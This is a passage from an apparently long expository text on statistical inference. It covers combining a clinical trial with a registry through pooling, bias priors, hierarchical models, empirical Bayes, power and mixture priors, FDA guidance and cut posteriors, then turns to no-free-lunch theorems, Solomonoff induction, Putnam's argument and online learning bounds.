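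Grünwald and Langford reply that in classification people often have no idea how the noise depends on the input. A prior over every possible classifier and every possible pattern of noise would restore consistency, but learning anything useful might then take far more data. Some Bayesian methods for decision trees, which sort inputs into groups by a series of questions, already do a version of this by giving each group its own error rate, which makes the model much larger. Wu and Martin similarly consider flexible models with infinitely many parameters excessive when the question concerns a single number.

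Enlarging the model can also make the answer worse for a particular purpose, such as classification. In another of Grünwald and Langford's examples, there are three classifiers, and on each input one of them, chosen at random, is right, while the other two make the same random guess. Each classifier is therefore wrong a third of the time. If the analyst adds all mixtures of the three to the model, the distribution closest to the truth in KL divergence is an equal mixture, whose log loss is 0.79 bits per label compared with 0.92 for any single classifier. But the mixture predicts by majority vote, and the two classifiers that guess always form a majority, so it is wrong half the time.

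Adding a parameter is better when the analyst can see what is wrong and can describe it with a few parameters, as with the scale. The case for a learning rate or a sandwich variance is strongest when the closest parameter, θ*, is still the quantity of interest and only its stated precision is in doubt. Neither remedy helps when θ* is not the quantity of interest, which is why the medical example called for a different loss. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their *Supplementary material* that SafeBayes cannot solve some problems with misspecified models either.

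## Combining data from unlike sources

Analysts often have several data sets on one question, and no single parameter value fits them all. Suppose a clinical trial with 100 people assigns a treatment at random and estimates that it raises a health score by 2 points, with a standard error of 1. A registry of 10,000 patients, whose doctors chose their treatment, gives an estimate of 5 points with a standard error of 0.1. Doctors may have preferred the treatment for patients who were going to improve anyway, so the registry may not measure the treatment's effect alone. Randomization prevents this problem in the trial, but the trial's small size makes its estimate less precise.

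Maximum likelihood with one common effect weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

(1 · 2 + 100 · 5) / (1 + 100) = 4.97, with a standard error of 0.10.

The trial hardly affects the combined estimate, because the registry has 100 times its weight. Yet the two estimates are 3 points apart, and if both sources measured the same effect, a gap this large would occur by chance only 0.3% of the time.

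One can instead assume that the registry measures the effect plus an unknown bias, and give the bias a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The variance of the registry's estimate then becomes 0.01 + s², and the combined estimate is 2 + 3/(1.01 + s²).

| Prior standard deviation of the bias, s | Estimated effect | Standard error | Likelihood of s, relative to the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
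| 0 (plain pooling) | 4.97 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 4.38 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 3.49 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited (a free bias) | 2.00 | 1.00 | – |

If the bias is unrestricted, the registry adds nothing to the estimate, because any registry result is then compatible with any effect. Between the extremes, the answer depends mostly on s, and the data contain little information about s because they include only one gap. The likelihood is highest at s = 2.8, where it is only 8 times as high as at 0.5 and twice as high as at 10. Enrolling more patients would measure this gap more precisely, but it would not show how large such gaps usually are.

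The data also cannot show which source is biased. The trial may have recruited unusually healthy people who had little room to improve, while the question concerns ordinary patients. If the trial is the biased source and s is 2, the estimate is 4.99 instead of 2.60, although both assumptions give the data the same probability. Choosing between them requires knowing how the data were collected.

### Exchangeability

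A sequence of observations is exchangeable if reordering it does not change its probability. The biased-coin model is exchangeable under any prior, because only the numbers of heads and tails matter. Conversely, Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that if a sequence of tosses is exchangeable and could continue forever, its probabilities are those of independent tosses with an unknown chance of heads, averaged over some prior. Someone who assumes only that the order of such tosses is irrelevant therefore has a model and a prior. The result can fail for sequences that must end. If an urn contains one red and one black ball, drawing both gives an exchangeable sequence, but the second ball always differs from the first, and no average of independent draws has that property.

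Plain pooling treats all 10,100 patients as exchangeable. Partial exchangeability is a weaker assumption, under which one may reorder patients within the trial or within the registry but not swap patients between them. Each source then has its own parameter, and the prior covers the parameters jointly. If the prior makes the two effects identical, the result is plain pooling, whereas if it makes them independent, neither source influences the estimate for the other. The joint prior therefore includes a judgement about how far the sources differ, and more patients from the same two sources do little to correct that judgement.

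With many sources, one can also treat the sources as exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes them. This is reasonable for eight schools that tried similar programmes but not for a trial and a registry, because we know which one used randomization. The statistician Kert Viele, whose firm designs Bayesian trials, considers the concept often irrelevant in practice. He argues in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* (Viele, 2026) that the benefit of combining studies depends on how close they are. He would rather use two studies with a small systematic difference than exchangeable studies that vary widely.

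### The hierarchical model and eight schools

The standard hierarchical model for several sources has two levels:

yⱼ ~ N(θⱼ, σⱼ²) and θⱼ ~ N(μ, τ²).

Here yⱼ is the estimate from source j, σⱼ its standard error and θⱼ its true effect. The true effects vary around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ, the between-source spread. For a given τ, the estimate of θⱼ is a weighted average of yⱼ and the estimated common mean, with a weight of τ²/(τ² + σⱼ²) on yⱼ. The estimate for a source with a larger standard error therefore moves a larger fraction of the way towards the mean. The James–Stein estimator shrinks measurements in a similar way.

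The best-known example is Donald Rubin's 1981 analysis of experiments on coaching for the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a US university admission test. Eight schools each estimated how many points their own coaching programme added. The table shows their results and the model's estimates for three values of τ.

| School | Measured effect | Standard error | Estimate if τ = 0 | Estimate if τ = 5 | Estimate if τ = 10 |
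|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 14.2 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 13.1 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Relative likelihood of τ | | | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The likelihood for τ peaks at zero. The schools' squared deviations from the common mean, each divided by its squared standard error, add up to 4.7, which is less than the 7 expected on average if every programme had the same effect. But the peak is shallow. The likelihood at τ = 10 points is still 40% of its value at zero, and the estimate for School A nearly doubles between the two.

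### Priors on the spread

A prior on τ has to resolve this, and some priors that look uninformative are in fact strong. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) fitted the eight schools data with three such priors. Under a uniform prior on τ, the posterior for τ lies mostly below 20, with a slight tail beyond. The probability that τ exceeds 10 points is about 21%, and the estimate for School A is about 11 points.

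The other two are inverse-gamma priors on τ², which software widely used because they make computation easy. An inverse-gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 1 puts most of its probability on values of τ between 0.5 and 5. The likelihood is nearly flat there, so the posterior for τ is almost the same as the prior. With both parameters at 0.001, the prior has an even sharper peak near zero. Under either prior, School A's estimate falls to about 8. Someone who chose these priors to influence the result as little as possible would be assuming from the start that the schools hardly differ.

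As the spread τ approaches zero, the likelihood approaches a positive constant, because no data can rule out a spread of exactly zero. A flat prior on log τ puts infinite weight on values of τ near zero, so the posterior is not a valid distribution. Inverse-gamma priors approach this flat prior as their parameters shrink, so the result depends on whether the analyst sets those parameters to 0.01 or 0.001.

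The problem is worse when there are few sources. When Gelman used only the first three schools, the uniform prior gave a posterior with an extremely long tail of unrealistically large spreads. He replaced it with a half-Cauchy prior, whose density is proportional to 1/(τ² + A²), and set A to 25 points, a little above any spread he expected. That removed most of the tail and left the rest of the posterior nearly unchanged. He recommended a uniform prior in general and a half-Cauchy type of prior when there are fewer than about five sources. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argued that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default.

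With one or two sources, the uniform prior amounts to concluding that τ is infinite, so the model does no shrinkage. The same happens if the bias in the registry has a uniform prior on s, and the analysis then discards the registry even if it agrees perfectly with the trial. A half-normal prior on s, which is the right half of a normal distribution centred on zero, avoids this but largely determines the answer. The estimated effect is 4.1 with a scale of 0.5, 3.3 with a scale of 1, and 2.7 with a scale of 2.

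Gelman (2018) reported in the blog post *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* that he had moved on from the uniform prior and now favoured a half-normal with scale 1. This prior assumes a suitable unit of measurement. In raw test points, it would imply that coaching works almost equally well in every school.

Evidence from other problems is a better source for this prior than convention. In 2012, Rebecca Turner and colleagues used nearly 15,000 meta-analyses from the Cochrane database of medical reviews to estimate how much results typically vary between studies. They found much less variation for deaths than for other outcomes. Someone combining three studies of a drug can use their estimated distribution as the prior on τ, although this assumes that the new problem resembles the old ones.

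A single data set with many kinds of variation can also be used to estimate the prior. Gelman analysed an experiment with nine sources of variation, such as rows, columns and treatments, and gave the nine spreads a common half-Cauchy distribution with an unknown scale. The estimated scale was 1.8, with a 95% range from 0.5 to 5.1. Most of the middle estimates were close to those from separate uniform priors, but the implausibly high upper ends of the ranges came down sharply.

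### Empirical Bayes

Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the data and then uses it as if it were known. It works well with many sources. Herbert Robbins, who introduced the name in 1956, showed that for counts one doesn't even need to assume a shape for the prior. If each person's count follows a Poisson distribution with its own rate, the expected rate of someone with count x is

(x + 1) · (number of people with count x + 1) / (number of people with count x).

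A standard application of Robbins' formula uses a year of claims at a European car insurer. Of 9,461 policyholders, 7,840 made no claims, 1,317 made one and 239 made two. The formula predicts 1,317/7,840 = 0.17 claims in the next year for someone who made none, and 2 · 239/1,317 = 0.36 for someone who made one. Maximum likelihood applied to each person separately would predict 0 and 1. The formula is unreliable for claim counts that few people have. Four policyholders made five claims and four made six, so it predicts 6 · 4/4 = 6 claims for those who made five.

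Eight schools are too few for empirical Bayes by maximum likelihood. The most likely spread τ between programme effects is zero, so the method estimates that every programme adds 7.7 points, with a standard error of 4.1. This treats zero spread as certain when the data only weakly favour it. Gelman describes a remedy, which is to use a prior that keeps the peak of the posterior for τ away from zero. For example, a prior proportional to τ moves the peak from 0 to about 7.

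For the trial and the registry, empirical Bayes sets s to its most likely value, 2.8, and gives an estimate of 2.33. This estimate is sensible, but its standard error of 0.94 does not include the uncertainty about s.

### Power priors

An analyst can also choose how much each outside patient counts by using a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the outside data to an exponent between 0 and 1 before combining it with the new data. This resembles the learning rate for a single source, but applies to only some of the data. With an exponent of ¼, each registry patient counts as a quarter of a trial patient, and the estimate is 4.88, barely changed because the registry is so large. Getting the same estimate as with s = 0.5, 4.38, takes an exponent of 0.038, which makes the 10,000 registry patients count as 385. Getting the same estimate as with s = 2, 2.60, requires them to count as 25.

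The two methods weight the registry differently as it grows. With a million patients, an exponent of 0.038 would make the registry count as 38,000 people. With a bias prior of standard deviation 0.5, it never counts as more than 400, because extra patients do not reduce the bias. The bias prior is therefore better when the concern is a systematic difference, while a fixed exponent suits data that are noisier than they look.

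One can learn the exponent from the agreement between the data sets. Lee and colleagues describe such a method, in which a trial in adults supplies the prior for a trial in children. If the true parameters differ, the exponent goes to zero as both trials grow in fixed proportion. This protects against bias, but with enough data the method would discard adult results that differ only trivially from the children's. In small samples, exponents learned from data can be erratic, as Ray and colleagues found for a single source.

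### Mixture priors for historical controls

A robust mixture prior combines a distribution based on the outside data with a much wider one, so that the outside data get less weight when they conflict with the new data. Suppose an analyst gives 50% weight to the registry's estimate taken at face value and 50% to a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. The trial's result of 2 is about 8 times as probable under the wide distribution, so the weight on the registry falls to 11% and the estimate is 2.35. If the trial had found 4, the weight on the registry would have risen to 86% and the estimate would have been 4.85.

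| Prior weight on the registry | Standard deviation of the wide part | Posterior weight on the registry | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 11% | 2.35 |
| 90% | 10 | 52% | 3.57 |
| 50% | 100 | 54% | 3.59 |

The last row is the Jeffreys–Lindley problem again. Making the wide part wider looks more cautious, but it increases trust in the registry.

The main use of such priors is to replace some of a trial's control group with controls from earlier trials. In a trial published in 2013 of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, only 6 of 30 patients received a placebo. The prior for the placebo response rate came from eight earlier trials and was equivalent to 43 patients, 11 of whom responded. One of the 6 new patients responded, so the posterior mean was 24%. The prior would have been dangerous if 5 of the 6 had responded, because the posterior mean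 would then have been only 33%. Mixing the prior with a uniform distribution given 20% weight would have raised that figure to 67%. With the actual data, the mixture would have given 25%, so here it barely changes the estimate when the old and new controls agree.

Viele points out that a mixture prior, by design, makes the current study non-exchangeable with the others by allowing some probability that it is completely different. He contrasts this with rules that set the weight directly from the observed gap between sources. The simplest such rule tests whether the sources differ and pools them if the difference is not significant. For the registry, a trial estimate of 3.0 would fail the test and be used alone, whereas an estimate of 3.1 would pass and become 4.98 after pooling. Such rules can even lead to rejecting a drug after one result and accepting it after a slightly worse one that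 agrees better with the earlier data.

### Regulators and borrowed data

On 12 January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). It covers trials whose main analysis is Bayesian, and much of it concerns the use of data from outside the trial, which statisticians call borrowing. In the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, agency statistician James Travis said that sponsors should start with a systematic search for all relevant evidence and give reasons for including or excluding each source. They should not leave out data that cast doubt on the drug. Evidence meant to support approval should ideally match the quality of a phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing.

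Travis described three applications. A phase 3 trial of Rebyota, a treatment made from donated stool that prevents recurrent gut infections, formally incorporated data from a phase 2 trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. A proposed study of a rare form of epilepsy would borrow data from trials of the same drug in other forms of epilepsy. A hierarchical model estimated the effects of the diabetes drug liraglutide separately for Asia, Europe, North America and the rest of the world.

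According to Viele, the draft encourages methods that can respond when new data conflict with the prior. The draft distinguishes static discounting, with a weight fixed in advance, from dynamic discounting, in which the weight depends on how well the data agree. The FDA's medical device division often prefers static weights, perhaps because devices change in small steps and conflicts are less likely.

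The draft also addresses error rates, because borrowing conflicts with the usual rules. Regulators normally allow an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of success. Suppose the trial succeeds if the posterior probability of a positive effect exceeds 97.5%, and the registry's bias is given a standard deviation of 2. If the true effect is zero, the trial succeeds 17% of the time when the registry estimate is 5 and 1.4% of the time when it is 0. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a registry estimate of 5, success is practically certain before the trial begins.

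A sponsor could raise the threshold until the error rate is 2.5% again, but the rule would then depend on the trial exactly as it does without the registry. In *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?*, Viele acknowledges recent papers showing that borrowing historical controls cannot increase a trial's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) under standard error control. He replies that the answer depends on what one controls, and that borrowing can reduce the number of false positive conclusions. The draft calls it "philosophically inconsistent" to judge a prior that assumes an effect by what happens when there is none. It allows sponsors and the agency to agree on other criteria, such as the probability that a decision is correct, averaged over a prior. This is coherent, but it moves the whole dispute to the prior, because if the agreed prior is wrong about the registry,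 the probability is wrong too.

In its comments to the FDA, ISPE, an international society of pharmacoepidemiologists, asked how the similarity between sources should determine the amount of borrowing. No formula can answer this from two data sets. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) expects the question to arise more often as treatments target smaller groups of patients, for whom large trials are impractical. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reports in *FDA revises master protocol guidance with new section on basket trials* that the FDA has added advice on trials that test one drug in several diseases. The European regulator, the EMA, has proposed its own guideline on Bayesian statistics.

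### Cutting the feedback

Sometimes one source is trustworthy and another is useful only for a different part of the problem. A cut posterior lets information flow from the trusted source to the doubtful one, but not back. Suppose φ is a parameter that data x₁ measure well, and a second model uses φ and another parameter θ to explain data x₂. The ordinary posterior and the cut posterior are

p(φ | x₁, x₂) · p(θ | φ, x₂) and p(φ | x₁) · p(θ | φ, x₂).

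The only change is that x₂ no longer influences φ. A standard example, from a 2015 paper by Martyn Plummer, concerns human papillomavirus (HPV) and cervical cancer in 13 populations. Surveys estimate the prevalence of the virus in each population, and a regression relates the cancer rate to that prevalence. In the ordinary posterior, the cancer counts revise the prevalence estimates. If the regression has the wrong form, this distorts figures that the surveys measured directly. The cut prevents this, while uncertainty in the survey estimates still carries over to the regression.

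In the example of the trial and the registry, the cut estimate of the effect is 2 points, which comes from the trial alone. The registry is used only to estimate its own bias, which is 3 points with a standard error of about 1. A cut does not condition on all the data, so the arguments for Bayesian updating do not support it. It can still be the better choice when an analyst knows that a model is wrong but cannot say how.

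Semi-modular inference is a compromise that applies an exponent between 0 and 1 to the feedback, where 0 gives the cut posterior and 1 the ordinary one. Lee and colleagues use held-out data to choose the exponent, and obtain a posterior distribution for it instead of a single value. They tested the method on sense-tagging, which identifies the meaning of a word in a passage, and report that it selected optimal or nearly optimal settings. The held-out data must represent the quantity of interest, and for the treatment effect only data from more trial patients would qualify.

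### Code lengths for one effect or two

Minimum description length offers another way to decide, by comparing the code length for one common effect with that for two separate effects. Separate effects fit better, which saves 6.4 bits, but they require an extra parameter, which takes ½ log₂ n bits under BIC. If n is the total number of patients, 10,100, the parameter takes 6.7 bits, so the common effect has the shorter code and the estimate for the trial's population is 4.97. If n is the size of the trial, 100, the parameter takes 3.3 bits, so separate effects have the shorter code and the estimate is 2.

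Here n = 100 is a better choice than n = 10,100, because the extra parameter is the gap between the two effects, and adding registry patients cannot make the estimate of that gap more precise than the trial allows. Its standard error is the same as if the gap had been measured directly in 99 patients. In Bayesian terms, using n = 10,100 is like giving the bias a prior standard deviation of about 100 points, which is implausibly wide when the estimated effects are 2 and 5. Using n = 100 is like a standard deviation of 10 points, which is still generous. With a standard deviation of 2, the Bayes factor favours a bias by 4.0 bits. Normalized maximum likelihood gives no independent answer, because it needs a luckiness function here, whose width plays the same role as the prior standard deviation.

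### Predictors that adapt as they read

A code can be built without deciding in advance whether the registry and the trial have the same effect. Suppose a predictor has processed the registry and now forecasts the trial patients' outcomes one at a time, starting from the registry's estimate with some allowance s for a difference. The table shows how much its total log loss exceeds that of the effect that fits best in hindsight.

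| Allowance for a difference, s | Extra bits for the 100 trial patients |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.4 |
| Equal mixture of these four | 3.7 |

The mixture's code length is at most 2 bits longer than that of the best of the four allowances, since each gets a quarter of the weight. As the trial data arrive, the weights move towards allowances that predict well, and the final estimate for trial patients is 2.66. For forecasting, this nearly removes the need to choose s in advance, because mixing a few candidates adds so little to the code length.

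When data are unlabelled, a predictor must also detect changes of source. Suppose 1,000 tosses come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, followed by 1,000 from a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. A single-coin model needs about 2,006 bits to encode the results, because about half of the 2,000 tosses are heads. A code that allows one switch, such as the switch distribution, needs about 960 bits, including 11 to specify when the switch occurs. Each toss after a correct switch saves about half a bit, so a stretch from one source must last about 20 tosses to make up for those 11 bits. If someone picks one of the two coins at random before every toss, the results are indistinguishable from those of a fair coin, and no predictor can separate the sources without labels.

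A model can compress the data well without identifying the treatment's effect. The code lengths are the same whether the registry or the trial is biased, and a model that predicts registry patients' outcomes perfectly may do so by learning which patients doctors choose to treat.

Large language models also make this kind of adaptive prediction. Developers train them by maximum likelihood on text pooled from millions of sources. Plain pooling failed for the registry, but a language model bases each prediction on the preceding text, so it can infer from a few lines whether the text is a contract or a recipe and predict accordingly. Any such predictor can also compress data. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG.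 It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. In 2025 Ziguang Li and colleagues reported that compressors based on large generative models produced files roughly half the size of those in leading conventional formats for images, audio and video.

These figures leave out the model. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A two-part description that included them would beat PNG only for collections of more than 900 gigabytes of raw images.

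## Whether one principle could be best everywhere

A language model can compress text, images and speech, but no compressor can shorten every file. Under the Kraft inequality, some codewords can be short only if others are long. The no-free-lunch theorems set a similar limit on learning from examples.

### Equal errors on unseen cases

In supervised learning, a learner sees some inputs with their correct labels and must predict the labels of other inputs. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which gives eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings. Once someone has tasted six kinds, only four labellings agree with what they know. Whatever they predict for the other two kinds, both predictions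 are right under one of the four labellings, only one is right under two of them, and neither is right under the last.

The same count gives the general result. Suppose there are m possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of n inputs. A target function assigns the correct label to every input. Of all possible target functions, k^(m−n) agree with the examples, and k^(m−n−1) of these give any one label to a given unseen input. Averaged uniformly over all target functions, every learner therefore has an error rate of 1 − 1/k on unseen inputs. With two labels, that is 50%, the same as random guessing. Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert published versions of this theorem in the mid-1990s, including one for noisy labels.

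The theorem applies when each prediction is scored as right or wrong, and it can fail for other loss functions. For example, averaged over all 4,096 sequences of 12 tosses, a forecaster who always says 0.5 has a log loss of 12 bits, while one who starts from a uniform prior on θ has a log loss of 12.86 bits.

Anti-cross-validation selects the candidate method that predicts held-out data worst, the opposite of cross-validation. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that each beats the other equally often over all target functions when wins are weighted by size. He concludes that preferring cross-validation requires an assumption about how the candidate methods relate to the problems people face, and that nobody has formalized this assumption.

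Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that experience with earlier problems doesn't help predict the next one if every possible series of problems counts equally. However many target functions someone has already discovered, every function is equally common as the next one among the series that remain possible. Natural selection doesn't help either. In their toy model, each creature computes a fixed function and survives a day only if its answer is right. If all functions are equally common at the start, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

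### What the uniform average assumes

Someone who gives every sequence of tosses the same probability is using the fair-coin model, and will still forecast a 0.5 chance of heads after 900 heads in 1,200 tosses. A uniform average over target functions likewise assumes that the labels of seen cases carry no information about those of unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore deny that the theorem makes all learners equally good. They see no reason to adopt the uniform distribution and think that Wolpert has to justify it.

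Wolpert says he uses the uniform distribution over target functions only as a tool and doesn't advocate it. He also has a version of his no-free-lunch theorem that compares learners over all possible distributions of target functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that weighting all those distributions equally is open to the same objection as weighting all target functions equally. This is a good reply to the claim that all learners are equivalent, but it doesn't establish which non-uniform distribution to believe, and Wolpert is right that preferring one learner requires some such assumption.

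A weaker statement holds without any averaging. For every rule that turns data alone into predictions, there is a problem on which it does badly and some other rule does well. Any such rule must favour some target functions over others. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where the numbers run from 0 to 18 and then start again. A function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which maps 0 to 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the three examples equally well but maps 0 to 9. Each belongs to a family of only 361 functions, so family size gives no reason to prefer the obvious guess.

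Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main point is that most standard methods need a second input besides the data, namely a model. Empirical risk minimization, for example, selects the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample from a list that the user supplies. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, its expected error exceeds that of the best of N classifiers by at most

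√(ln N / 2n).

With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, selecting the classifier with the fewest mistakes gives an expected error within 1.9 percentage points of the best classifier's. Selecting the one with the most mistakes gives an expected error within 1.9 points of the worst classifier's. Whatever the target function is, the expected error from minimizing mistakes can therefore be at most about 4 points higher than from maximizing them, but it can be nearly 100 points lower.

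This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem when there are far more possible inputs than examples. For the vast majority of target functions, every classifier on the list is wrong about half the time, so the two methods hardly differ. The perverse method is slightly better on a huge number of target functions and the sensible one is much better on a few, so their uniform averages are equal. Wolpert objects that guarantees of this kind usually hold the unknown target function fixed and average over data sets, even though the analyst knows the data. Bayesians often make the same objection to frequentist guarantees, and answering it requires a prior over target functions.

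If a justification depends on a model, the model also needs to be justified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that justifying the model leads back to earlier inferences, which have their own assumptions, and eventually to David Hume's problem of why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past.

### Solomonoff's prior over programs

One response is to leave nothing out and put a prior on every predictor that a computer program can define. Solomonoff's 1964 theory did this, and Leonid Levin made the mathematics rigorous a few years later. Imagine a universal computer, which can run any program, and feed it a program whose bits come from tosses of a fair coin. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the sequence x. A particular stretch of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so short programs get most of the weight. The result is a mixture of all the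 predictors νᵢ that programs can define, with weights wᵢ:

M(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x).

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so M(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ νᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ.

If a predictor has a weight of 2^(−100), the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 100 bits, whether the sequence has a thousand tosses or a billion. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, stresses that this bound holds for every sequence, with no assumption about what produced it.

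A second bound applies if the data do come from a computable distribution μ. Its Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes it. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives K(μ) ln 2 as an upper bound on the expected total of the forecasts' squared errors over an endless sequence. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the expected total is at most about 69, and the forecast probability of heads will be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 3,500 tosses on average. The bound doesn't restrict when those tosses occur. Solomonoff published the first version of the bound 14 years after his original proposal, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

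The weights depend on the programming language, so choosing a language is again choosing a prior. A program for one universal computer also runs on another if an interpreter precedes it, so switching computers changes the bounds only by a constant, roughly the length of the interpreter. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that the forecasts succeed in the long run even for terrible choices of computer. But *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that the interpreter can be arbitrarily long, so a bad enough choice makes the error bounds arbitrarily large. Given almost any distribution over sequences of a fixed length, some universal computer yields it. After the 12 tosses, one such computer therefore supports a forecast of 99% heads and another a forecast of 1%.

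Ebtekar and colleagues try to remove the arbitrariness by giving the computer access to everything the observer already knows. What counts as a short description depends on that knowledge. For example, "Text of Hamlet" is enough only for someone who already has the play. They prove that, apart from a constant that depends on the basic computer, another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff's method only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the observer lacks. They also prove that no short program can create such information. This deals well with the worry that a specialist would beat the universal method by knowing more. The method is still biased towards short programs, and Ebtekar and colleagues agree that every predictor has to start from some bias that the data didn't supply.

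Advocates often present Solomonoff's prior as a justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Sterkenburg doubts this, because its guarantee comes from giving every predictor some weight, and mathematicians can define the same priors without treating all programs of equal length as equally probable.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's forecasts, because some programs run forever without producing the next digit and no general method can identify them all in advance. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already proved in 1963 that any predictor that eventually catches on to every computable pattern must itself be uncomputable. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted formal rules for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis.

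For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence of coin tosses that it predicts badly. Each toss is heads if the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 or less, and tails otherwise. The predictor then loses at least 1 bit on every toss. But the sequence is computable, because this rule generates it, so someone who knows the rule can predict it perfectly.

A forecaster with a uniform prior on θ predicts badly if each toss is the outcome to which it gives the lower probability, with heads chosen when there is a tie. Its first forecast is 0.5, so the first toss is heads. It then gives heads 2/3, so the second toss is tails, which returns its forecast to 0.5. Repeating this produces the alternating sequence H T H T H T. After 12 tosses the forecaster has lost 13.55 bits, while one that assumes a fair coin has lost 12. Mixing in a predictor of alternating tosses solves this case,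 but the mixture is also computable, so the same method produces another sequence that it predicts badly.

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) quotes Putnam's conclusion that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine" and proves several results of this kind without averaging over problems. For example, suppose a rule predicts each coin toss from the earlier ones, and succeeds if it is right on every toss from some point on. Any such rule succeeds on only countably many of the uncountably many possible sequences. For some learning tasks, every rule has a rival that succeeds in all the same cases and in others too.

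Solomonoff's method escapes Putnam's argument only because it isn't computable. Levin widened the set of candidates to include programs that may stop producing output, and the probabilities of their outputs can be approximated from below. Unlike the set of all fully computable predictors, this larger set contains a mixture of all its members. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg uses a second diagonal argument to show that no algorithm can approximate this ratio from below. We can only compute a series of provisional answers that converges on the forecast, with no way to tell how close the current one is.

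Defenders see the method as an ideal that practical methods approximate. Ebtekar and colleagues think that large neural networks may generalize well because they approximate it, and describe a network that researchers trained on the output of random programs with this aim. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal computer, so the advice to approximate the ideal excludes nothing. Stopping the calculation after a fixed time also makes the forecasts computable, so Putnam's argument applies to them. Sterkenburg's objection is persuasive against using the ideal as guidance, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network's bias towards short programs explains its success.

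Putnam's conflict also affects attempts to assign probabilities to the sentences of a scientific language. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider languages that include arithmetic, which most sciences need. If every truth of arithmetic must get probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, so no program can compute them. If only provable sentences must get probability 1, the probabilities can be defined, but still no program can compute them.

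### Keeping up with a given set of predictors

The online learning guarantee that Steinhardt cited is one that computers can deliver, because the user lists the competitors in advance. Suppose there are N predictors, and each loses between 0 and 1 on every round. The exponentially weighted forecaster starts with equal weights, follows the weighted average of the predictors' advice, and after each round multiplies each predictor's weight by e^(−η · loss). For a suitable learning rate η, its total loss after n rounds exceeds that of the best predictor in hindsight by at most

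√((n/2) ln N).

This theorem comes from Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi's 2006 textbook, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates. With ten predictors, the excess is at most 34 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.034 per round, and at most 0.0034 per round after 100,000 rounds. If the loss is log loss and η is 1, the weights are posterior probabilities, and the excess is at most log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits for a sequence of any length. This is the same bound as for Solomonoff's mixture, with ten competitors instead of infinitely many.

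The sequence can be anything, including one that an opponent designs, but the theory in Orabona (2019), *Online Learning*, requires the losses to be convex functions of the prediction. The guarantee is also only relative to the best of the ten predictors. If that predictor loses 0.4 per round, the forecaster may lose 0.434, and if every toss is unpredictable, no forecaster does better than chance. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, which limit how well a learner does, not how much worse it does than a particular competitor.

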